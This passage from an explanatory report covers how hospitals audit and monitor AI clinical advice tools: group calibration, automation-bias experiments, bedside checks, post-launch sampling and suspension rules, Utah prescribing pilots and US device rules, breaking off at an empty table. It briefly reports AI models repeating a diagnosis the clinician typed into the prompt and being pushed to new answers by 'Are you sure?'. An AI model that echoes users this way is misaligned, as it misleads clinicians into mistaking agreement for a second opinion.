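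Later outcomes are a useful check, but they can be biased. Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used American algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used the cost of care as a measure of illness, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A matched-pair test that changed only the patient's race would not have exposed this, because the bias came through the spending. Hospital admission can be biased in a similar way, since it depends on a doctor's decision and on whether a bed is free. Death, intensive care or an emergency return within a few days depends less on the first doctor's judgment, but these events are rarer.

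### Calibration by group

A confidence score can be well calibrated overall but misleading for one group. Suppose a tool gives a batch of answers with 90% confidence, and is right on 90% of those about English speakers but only 75% of those about patients who need an interpreter. If one patient in ten needs an interpreter, overall accuracy is 88.5%, and the tool looks well calibrated. But a hospital that follows these answers without review will act on wrong advice two and a half times as often for patients who need an interpreter. Auditors should therefore calculate accuracy at each confidence level separately for each group, with enough cases to make the figures meaningful.

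A triage level can also be calibrated, meaning that men and women placed at that level have the same chance of admission. In EQUITRIAGE, the hospital had admitted 57% to 58% of both the men and the women DeepSeek placed at level 2, and 43% of both at level 3. (These figures include transfers and deaths.) The largest gap between the sexes at any of the five levels was 1.3 percentage points. DeepSeek tied for fairest of the five models by this measure, but it also had the strongest tendency to rate women as less urgent than matched men.

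Both results can be true because a shift of this size barely changes calibration. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same illnesses, a tool places 500 of the men at level 2, where 58% need admission, and 500 at level 3, where 43% do. It does the same for the women, except that it moves 44 of them from level 2 to level 3, and half of those 44 need admission. Among women, the admission rate is then 58.8% at level 2 and 43.6% at level 3. Both rates are within one percentage point of the men's, although 44 women will wait longer than men with the same illnesses.

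The comparison of real admission rates for women and men may be weaker than it looks. If Young and Matthews counted both versions of each case, every woman had a matching male case with the same admission outcome, so the rates would be similar almost automatically.

Calibration can also conflict with equal error rates, as Chouldechova proved in 2017. Suppose that 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones need admission. A tool flags some patients as urgent, and in both age groups, 60% of the patients it flags need admission, as do 10% of those it doesn't flag. The tool is equally calibrated for the two groups. Yet for every 1,000 patients in each group, it misses 40 of the 400 older patients who need admission (10%) and 80 of the 200 younger ones (40%). A hospital has to decide which kind of equality matters for each decision, and for triage the share of emergencies missed usually matters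 more.

### Language, dialect and patient outcomes

Adding the label "requires interpreter" tests only how a model responds to the label, not whether it can correctly interpret a message in Spanish or a symptom described in dialect. Young and Matthews cite research outside medicine in which models made racially biased decisions based on dialect alone. To test for this in medical advice, auditors can ask speakers of the dialect to rewrite real messages, and have clinicians who know the dialect confirm that the symptoms are unchanged. When testing another language, bilingual clinicians should grade the answer in the language the patient will read, since a correct plan can become wrong in translation.

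Jarrett and colleagues linked a matched-pair audit of emergency triage to patients' outcomes, as Young and Matthews describe. Age and a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness, substance use or frequent visits led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed this harm, so hospitals should also test the social details that staff routinely write in the chart.

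## Checking a single recommendation before acting on it

An audit measures how often a tool goes wrong, but a doctor with one plan on the screen has to decide whether that plan is safe to follow. The assistant in the invented audit fails on about one case in four, and an urgent care doctor may have only a few minutes to notice. Six checks fit into that time:

1. Before reading the advice, note the likeliest diagnosis, the most dangerous one that fits, and what to do next.
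2. Compare each fact about the patient in the advice with the chart, or ask the patient.
3. Open the cited source and find the passage that supports the claim.
4. Look up the dose, interactions and contraindications (reasons not to use a drug) in a drug reference.
5. Ask what the advice leaves out.
6. Decide whether the possible harm calls for more checking, such as a colleague's opinion.

### A worked case

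Suppose a 72-year-old man has had a hot, swollen knee since yesterday and has a temperature of 38.1°C. He has had gout in his big toe twice, and he takes apixaban, a blood thinner. The assistant's plan describes the knee problem as a gout flare and his kidney function as normal. It recommends naproxen 500 mg twice a day, citing a gout guideline, and a return visit if the knee hasn't settled in a week.

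Before opening the plan, the doctor wrote "probably gout, could be an infected joint, needs fluid from the knee today". The plan doesn't mention testing the fluid. Without that test, the doctor can't tell gout from an infection, because both can cause a fever, and an infection can ruin a joint within days.

The doctor finds in the chart that the normal kidney result is four years old. Last month's result shows severely reduced function, with an eGFR (a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood) of 28. The doctor then reads in the drug reference that naproxen is not advised for patients with an eGFR that low, and that taking it with apixaban can cause bleeding.

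The citation is accurate, since the guideline does list naproxen among the first choices for a gout flare. But it doesn't help here, because it isn't evidence that this man has gout rather than an infection.

A doctor who caught only the kidney error might switch the man to prednisone, a common alternative for gout when the kidneys are weak. Prednisone would be easier on his kidneys but could worsen an untreated joint infection. The missing joint fluid test is the more dangerous fault, and checking the plan's statements one by one would not have revealed it. The doctor sends the man to hospital to have the fluid tested the same day.

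The amount of checking should depend on the possible harm. For any new drug, the doctor should check the chart and a drug reference. If following the advice would mean sending home someone who might have a dangerous condition, the doctor should do every check and ask a colleague if doubt remains. A second person should also review advice that is hard to verify because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to software more as checking gets harder.

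Researchers have at least partly tested the first and third checks, but the others rest on judgement. Most experiments give physicians a short written case that contains all the facts, so there is no chart for the advice to contradict. Support for these other checks is indirect. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM, and wrong dosing advice was the most common hallucination in the Chinese prescription study.

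### How often clinicians catch errors

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan planted errors in a model's advice to see whether trained physicians would notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points.

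Physicians in the trial's comparison group also had ChatGPT's advice, but without the planted errors. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. KAUST's announcement of a talk, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), wrongly describes the comparison group as unassisted.

A smaller Spanish study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), did compare doctors with and without AI. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The software produced suggestions every time but showed them in only some consultations. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if it was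 hidden. These figures are adjusted, and the difference could be due to chance. Doctors often made the same mistake as the software without seeing its suggestion, so a study that counts every match as automation bias will overstate the problem. Seeing the suggestions also helped doctors, who had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

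Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

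Other experiments have found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether a measurement was above or below a 25% threshold, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make changes from right to wrong more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

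How much clinicians say they trust a tool is a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

All these studies used invented or archived cases, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared physicians' notes with and without a chatbot's assessment and detected no difference, which is evidence against physicians copying the assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors, and the comparison could easily miss a few cases in which a physician adopted a wrong assessment.

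### Forming a view first

The best clinical test of the first check does not clearly support it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see a customised GPT-4's analysis either before or after giving their own. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. But clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

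The AI in that trial was usually right, scoring 87% on its own, and the team did not plant errors. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong, which is when an independent view should help most.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this, but with trainee teachers. They worked through 12 classroom scenarios, and half of the AI recommendations were misleading. Compared with those who had not first recorded their own judgement, those who had were more likely to give a fully correct answer when the advice was misleading (1.9 times the odds) and less likely when it was good (0.82 times the odds). The lower odds with good advice could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss. Interviews with clinicians in *Towards accurate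 differential diagnosis with large language models* suggested how such a loss could arise, because they tended to stick to the diagnoses they had listed before seeing the model's list.

On this evidence, forming a view first is a reasonable precaution with little downside, especially when a wrong answer would be dangerous. But the doctor should keep that view out of the prompt. In Everett's trial, the clinicians who went first gave the AI their assessment before it produced its analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. If a doctor types "I think this is gout", the AI may repeat that diagnosis, and the doctor may mistake it for a second opinion.

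### Opening the cited source

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what happens when physicians read the sources an AI tool cites. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, a retrieval tool built on an open model. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of that gain may have come from thinking about each question a second time.

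Checking whether the citations support an answer helps identify errors. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians considered at least one citation supportive, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Those percentages imply that CORA got 24 questions wrong and that 11 of those answers had a citation that seemed to support them, so a doctor who relied on the citation check alone would have missed nearly half of the errors.

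A citation that seemed supportive also changed what physicians did. The table covers cases where either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

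Every physician in this study answered before seeing CORA's answer, but this did not protect them when the evidence for a wrong answer looked good.

The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and it doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already convinced may have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary citation quality experimentally.

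Still, the result suggests a stricter way to read a source. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the advice is right for this patient. The doctor can ask whether the passage would read the same if the advice were wrong, as the gout guideline would have in the case of the swollen knee. (US rules also depend partly on whether clinicians can review the basis for a tool's advice, as a later section explains.)

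### Ignoring good advice

A doctor who distrusts everything the tool produces will avoid its errors but lose its help. The randomised study that accompanied NOHARM found that this loss of help was the main problem. Wu and colleagues had 101 US generalist physicians each write plans for six of the benchmark's cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked.

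Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but only 72 sent GPT-5.4 any messages, averaging 1.8 per case. The physicians left many appropriate recommendations from the transcripts out of their plans. Even with AI, they scored below the leading models working alone. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' plans, including the bad ones, would have produced higher scores than either the original plans or GPT-5.4's answers.

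The scoring may exaggerate the loss, because a busy physician might do some of the required counselling and follow-up without writing it down. Physicians who chose to use AI also scored much higher than those who didn't, but they were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the difficulty of their cases.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, shows that rejecting an accurate tool's recommendations can lead to many wrong diagnoses. The tool was an image classifier, not a language model. Clinicians' first diagnoses differed from its recommendation in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right 95.9% of the time when they accepted the recommendation and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it. Even professors of otology were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they overruled it.

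In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times and gave up their own right answer for its wrong one 17 times. They lost more than three times as many correct answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice. Of the 219 cases in which only CORA or only the physician was right at first, CORA was right in 171. With a weaker tool or a more expert doctor, the balance could be reversed.

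These counts weight all errors equally, regardless of harm. A doctor who ignores good advice usually gives the same care as without the tool, while following bad advice can cause new harm, for example if a man with failing kidneys is given naproxen. This suggests accepting cheap, safe advice more readily, such as an extra blood test or a warning about when to come back, and wanting stronger evidence before starting a risky drug or ruling out a dangerous condition. Before finishing, the doctor can also go through the tool's suggestions and give a reason for each one left out. Nobody in Wu's study had to do this, so its value is a matter of judgement.

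### Showing confidence and reasons

Vendors often try to help clinicians judge advice by displaying the model's confidence or its reasoning. A study by Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, examined both. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers interpreted 100 chest-imaging cases with help from one of two models. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o was right 27% of the time working from the images themselves.

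Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise make each of these errors 40% of the time, better rationales would lower the rate of rejecting correct suggestions to about 35% and raise the rate of accepting incorrect ones to about 53%.

In one case, the model wrongly suggested that a woman with a mass in her chest wall had synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, the model correctly identified a rare fungal infection and gave an excellent rationale. Three of the five readers had been wrong beforehand, and all five were right afterwards.

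Expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), so a persuasive explanation is probably most dangerous when clinicians are working outside their own field.

A larger experiment seems to favour showing reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

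Spitzer and colleagues' data give little support for their conclusion that explanations help physicians find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they didn't. The reasoning group also got better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning had no significant advantage in the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, although it still had one in a regression that adjusted for correctness.

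The ranked list did worst when the model was wrong. Radiologists followed an incorrect first choice 63% to 80% of the time, even though the list included four alternatives. Visual explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

Showing the model's confidence looks more promising, but only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. In Song's study, high model confidence was associated with better use of the advice (odds ratio 3.82), though less so among experts. The researchers did not assign confidence levels at random, so readers may have done better on high-confidence cases partly because the advice was more often right. A score that is almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones would make bad advice look reliable,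 so a hospital should check the score's AUROC on its own cases before showing it to doctors.

### Asking another model, or the same one again

A second model can supply a warning that the first one doesn't. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating, averaged from the ratings of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

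This is the best evidence for any of the common remedies, but the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. Errors were also far more common in the trial than they should be in practice. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong plans and 10% of right ones. If half of all plans are wrong, about 89% of red lights are correct. If only 5% of plans are wrong, about 30% of red lights are correct, and doctors may learn to ignore them.

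Wu and colleagues also tested models reviewing each other's plans, with no clinicians involved. Scores improved by 2.6 points more when a model reviewed a different model's plan than when it reviewed its own. The final reviewer had to be a strong model, and some combinations made the plans worse.

Qazi's result suggests that a second AI model can catch some of the first one's hallucinations. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, is more pessimistic, warning in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that using AI to check AI means comparing hallucinations instead of catching them. Models can share mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks, but disagreement is a good reason to check further. If the hospital allows patient details to be entered into both models, the doctor should give the second one the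 original question without the first one's answer.

Asking the same model again takes less effort and can show that its answer is unstable, as it did in the consistency check by Kalai and colleagues. The doctor needs to ask in a new conversation, because a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" can push the model towards a different answer without any new evidence. Several clinicians in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* noticed that their follow-up questions could lead the model to inaccurate conclusions.

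It may be more useful to ask the chatbot what information is missing. Lange and colleagues built a framework called BODHI to make models identify these gaps unprompted. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that it raised the rate of appropriate clarifying questions from under 8% to 97% in one model and from zero to about 74% in another. The team has tested it only on written cases, and more questions do not necessarily lead to better decisions. But a doctor can try the same approach with any chatbot. For the man with the swollen knee, the doctor could ask what else might cause these symptoms and which test would distinguish between the possibilities.

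## Monitoring a tool after it goes into use

A doctor who checks every recommendation may catch individual errors, but won't notice that the tool fails slightly more often than it did six months ago. To find that out, the hospital has to keep testing the tool after staff start using it. (Later sections cover when the law requires this.)

### Why an audit expires

An audit describes one version of a tool, as certain clinicians used it for certain patients. The vendor can change the tool without changing how it looks. It might switch to a newer model, rewrite the prompt that tells the model how to answer, or add a guideline to the library the tool searches. Any of these could improve most answers and make a few worse. For example, if doctors complained that the tool's plans for patients were too long and the vendor told the model to be brief, the model might stop saying when the patient should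 come back.

The patients change too. If the hospital in the invented audit opened a clinic for people with kidney disease, more of its assistant's answers would concern patients for whom the standard dose is wrong. The failure rate could rise even though the software had not changed.

Changes in how clinicians use the tool are harder to see. A doctor may check every dose in the first week but read only the first line of each plan after a few months of good answers. Staff may also start asking about things the auditors never tested, such as doses for children.

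### Recording versions and rerunning the cases

The hospital should keep a dated record of every component that can alter the advice. These include the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature and reasoning settings, the search library, the drug database, and the software that selects which parts of the chart the model reads. If failures increase in March, staff can then check what changed in February. A vendor may refuse to disclose its prompt, but it can number each version and tell the hospital when the number changes.

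The hospital can ask for notice of model changes in its contract. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers a pilot of AI prescribing, requires written approval, signed by all parties, for the company to change its safety protocol. A hospital that wants similar control should name the model version in the contract, because otherwise the vendor could replace the model without changing anything the contract describes.

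After each change, the auditors rerun a fixed set of cases, ideally before staff get the new version. Suppose the vendor updates the assistant in the invented audit, and the number of plans that pass falls from 147 to 136 out of 200. Because both versions answered the same cases, the auditors can compare the results case by case. Sixteen plans went from pass to fail and five went from fail to pass, and McNemar's exact test on that split gives a p-value of about 0.03. If the two versions had answered different cases, chance could easily have explained the fall (p ≈ 0.23). Clinicians should also read the 16 new failures, since they may have a common cause that the vendor can fix.

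Rerunning the cases every month is worthwhile even if the vendor announces no updates, because some come without notice. The reference standard also needs updating when guidelines change, or a tool that follows the new guideline will fail. Each rerun exposes the cases to the vendor, so the auditors should regularly add new private ones.

### How many live answers to review

The fixed set can't detect a change in the patients or in how doctors use the tool. To detect these changes, clinicians have to review live advice, using the same grading rules as in the original audit. They need a random sample, which gives a fair estimate of the error rate, and a risk-based sample, which is better for finding dangerous errors. The risk-based sample might include every new prescription for a blood thinner, every patient with chest pain whom the doctor sent home, and every patient who came back within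 three days. As in the original audit, the hospital should report results from the two samples separately.

If a tool makes serious errors at rate p, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True rate of serious errors | Sample of 30 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 87% | over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 39% | 92% |
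| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |

If a tool's true error rate is 2%, a hospital that reviews 30 answers a week will see no errors in more than half of all weeks. It would need about five weeks of reviews to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A tool may make serious errors even if a review finds none. By the same formula, if the true rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no serious errors about 5% of the time, so finding none in 100 is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. This upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of cases reviewed. For 500 cases with no serious errors, it is 0.6%, which would mean 60 serious errors a year in a hospital that used the tool for 10,000 patients a year.

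These limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If they noticed only 80%, the limit after 100 clean reviews would be about 3.7%. The limits depend on the number of answers reviewed and hardly at all on the percentage of the tool's answers that number represents. A 10% sample is 500 reviews for a tool that gives 5,000 answers a month, but only five for one that gives 50.

### Deciding in advance when to suspend the tool

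The hospital should decide before launch which results would lead it to suspend the tool. After an error, staff can easily find reasons to treat it as an exception, especially if they like the tool or the hospital has paid for it.

The rules for suspending a tool have to allow for chance. Suppose the hospital has accepted a 2% rate of serious errors, and the tool's true rate is still 2%. If the hospital suspended the tool whenever a weekly sample of 30 contained a serious error, it would suspend it in 45% of weeks. Requiring three or more errors would reduce false alarms to about 2% of weeks, or roughly one a year. If the true rate jumped to 10%, the hospital would still detect the change within one week 59% of the time and within two weeks 83% of the time. It would take much longer to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, so it should also add up the results over several months.

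A plan for the urgent care assistant might look like this, with limits that the hospital would set for itself:

| Check | When | Result that suspends the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 200 fixed cases | Before each update, and monthly | A newly missed emergency that recurs on a second run, or a significant rise in failures |
| 30 random live plans | Weekly | Three or more serious errors |
| All live plans in the risk-based sample | Weekly | One error that could have killed or disabled a patient |
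| Incident reports | Within one working day | One serious injury that reviewers trace to the advice |

Someone on duty must have the authority to switch the tool off, and staff need to know what to do without it. The plan should also include conditions for bringing the tool back, such as a corrected version that passes the fixed cases. If the tool has been preventing errors, suspending it will allow more of them, so the hospital may prefer to suspend a single use, such as dosing, and keep the rest.

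### Utah's prescribing pilots

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Physicians do less checking as the pilot moves through its three stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of each stage.

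| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least four weeks) | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval.

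With one prescription for each of 100 patients, the agreement target is a rough test. An AI whose true agreement rate was 92% would reach 95% by chance about 18% of the time, and one whose true rate was exactly 95% would fall short about 38% of the time. The target may also be too easy to meet, because evidence on automation bias suggests that physicians who see the AI's prescription can approve it even when they would have prescribed something else on their own. Nolla could check this by having physicians write their own plan for some of the patients before seeing the AI's. It should also grade the disagreements by harm.

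A lack of serious adverse events in the first stage would be weak evidence of the AI's safety, because two physicians could stop a bad prescription. The second stage is the first real test of the AI's own decisions. If it covers 400 patients, bringing the total to 500, and none has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. (KSL describes this stage as covering the next 500 or so patients, which would lower the limit to 0.6%.) That limit may be low enough for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but it would not be for riskier drugs. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he sees promise in using such tools for urinary tract infections and flu.

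In the third stage, if the AI wrote 300 prescriptions a month, physicians would review a sample of 30. An error rate of 2% would mean about six wrong prescriptions a month, and the sample would contain none of them in more than half of months. Reviewing every side effect and escalation should catch many errors that patients notice, and the weekly check-ins that KSL describes give patients a chance to report them. But a patient whose rash was never acne might blame the cream for not working and stop using the app.

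The state receives monthly reports. The agreement allows Nolla to share data with outside auditors the state has vetted, and bars it from using its terms of service to avoid liability for medical harm.

Utah had already had a dispute over suspension. An AI from the company Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions there since January 2026. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they find no errors in the first 250, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

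A state spokesperson said Doctronic's data showed that its AI matched doctors' decisions in more than 99% of cases (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors refuse a renewal. If they approved 99% of requests, software that approved everyone would match them 99% of the time and miss every patient who should have been refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) addresses this by requiring separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals in each monthly report. Doctronic must also send excerpts from a random sample of cases, and report complaints and any harm it learns of.

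Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes a letter of 20 April 2026 in which Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time for any reason, but its termination clause doesn't name a result that would require the state to do so. Naming one would have given the board and the state a shared test to apply, though it would not have settled every objection.

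### An assistant built into the health record

In a preprint from August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, which summarises patients' notes inside the electronic record, while it was in use across Mount Sinai's seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters and built software to split each summary into small claims and flag hallucinations. The software flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary.

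Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts is stronger than the data support. The checking software flagged 11.79% of the facts, but physicians had checked the finished software on only five summaries, where they agreed with it on 96.95% of 295 claims. If it were wrong on 3% of claims everywhere, the true fabrication rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether its mistakes were false alarms or misses. Five summaries are also too few to be sure of the 3%. Even 9% would be high for a document that doctors may read instead of the notes, although the figure doesn't show how many of the errors could have changed a patient's care.

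On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes. This may not be the cherry-picking that Yesil Science calls it, because hospital notes repeat one another a great deal and a good summary might need only a few. To tell whether the tool left out anything important, a reviewer would need a list of required facts, like the audit's list of required actions.

When the researchers regenerated the summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. This is a strict test, since one small difference between two summaries of about 60 claims each could make the pair fail. Still, a hospital that wants to compare summaries from before and after an update first needs to measure how much they vary without one.

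### What override rates and surveys leave out

Many hospitals track how often clinicians reject a tool's advice, because the software can log it automatically. This override rate doesn't measure whether the clinicians were right. In the invented audit, 53 of the 200 plans were bad. Suppose doctors reject 40 of the 200, an override rate of 20%. If 35 of those 40 are bad, the doctors follow only 18 bad plans. If only five are bad, they follow 48 bad plans and reject 35 good ones, with the same override rate.

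If doctors reject a tool's advice less often over time, the advice may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking it. Clinicians can tell these apart by grading a random sample of accepted advice and another of rejected advice.

Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits made to Kenyan clinics in 2024, where a language model built into the medical record commented on clinicians' notes. They judged that its advice on managing patients followed local guidelines in 99% of visits, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The reviewers also found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. A clinician who changed nothing may therefore have missed good advice, rejected dangerous advice or had nothing to correct.

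Incident reports capture a problem only if somebody notices it and connects it to the tool. A missing referral may be discovered months later, at another hospital. A rise in reports may only mean that staff have learned how to file them, so a low count doesn't prove that the tool is safe.

Surveys measure what clinicians think of a tool, which can differ from how accurate it is. In the Mount Sinai study, 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed found the software easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. A hospital that asked only about ease of use would have seen an excellent result for a tool with a serious accuracy problem. Usage figures don't measure accuracy either. Griot, in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, takes sustained use of a Belgian hospital's assistant as a sign that such systems can deliver "consistent value".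 Sustained use is good evidence that staff find an assistant convenient, but they could keep using one that sometimes leaves out an allergy.

### Whether the tool improves care

These checks can show that a tool has become worse, but not whether patients are better off with it. That requires comparing care that uses the tool with similar care that doesn't. The best-known example comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reviews the clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible errors, but the clinician makes every decision.

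Penda began with decision trees that gave reminders for common conditions, but these couldn't handle the variety of patients its clinicians saw. It then tried an early language-model assistant. Its quality team read through cases to see how clinicians might have acted on the advice, and Penda then developed the version it later studied.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the care and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In a survey, every clinician who had used the tool said it improved the quality of their care. The survey alone would not have shown that about five in six of the errors remained.

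OpenAI supplied the model, so it had a stake in the result. The physicians rated visits from the records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. The study is still stronger evidence than any override rate because it compares the errors themselves. Penda had to encourage its clinicians to use the tool, so a hospital that installs similar software without doing the same may not see the same improvement.

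## What United States rules require

A US hospital can start using an AI advice tool without running most of the tests described so far. The legal requirements depend first on whether the tool is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence from the maker before the tool goes on sale. Other rules apply to the hospitals and clinicians who use the tool, whether or not it is a device.

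### The four criteria for exemption

Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges that intention partly from the maker's claims. A maker that advertises early detection of sepsis might not escape regulation by stating that the tool is for information only.

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took some clinical decision support (CDS) software out of the legal definition of a device. CDS software gives clinicians recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in this table. The examples come from FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March town hall at which agency staff explained how they read the law.

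| To be exempt, the software must | Example that meets the criterion | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
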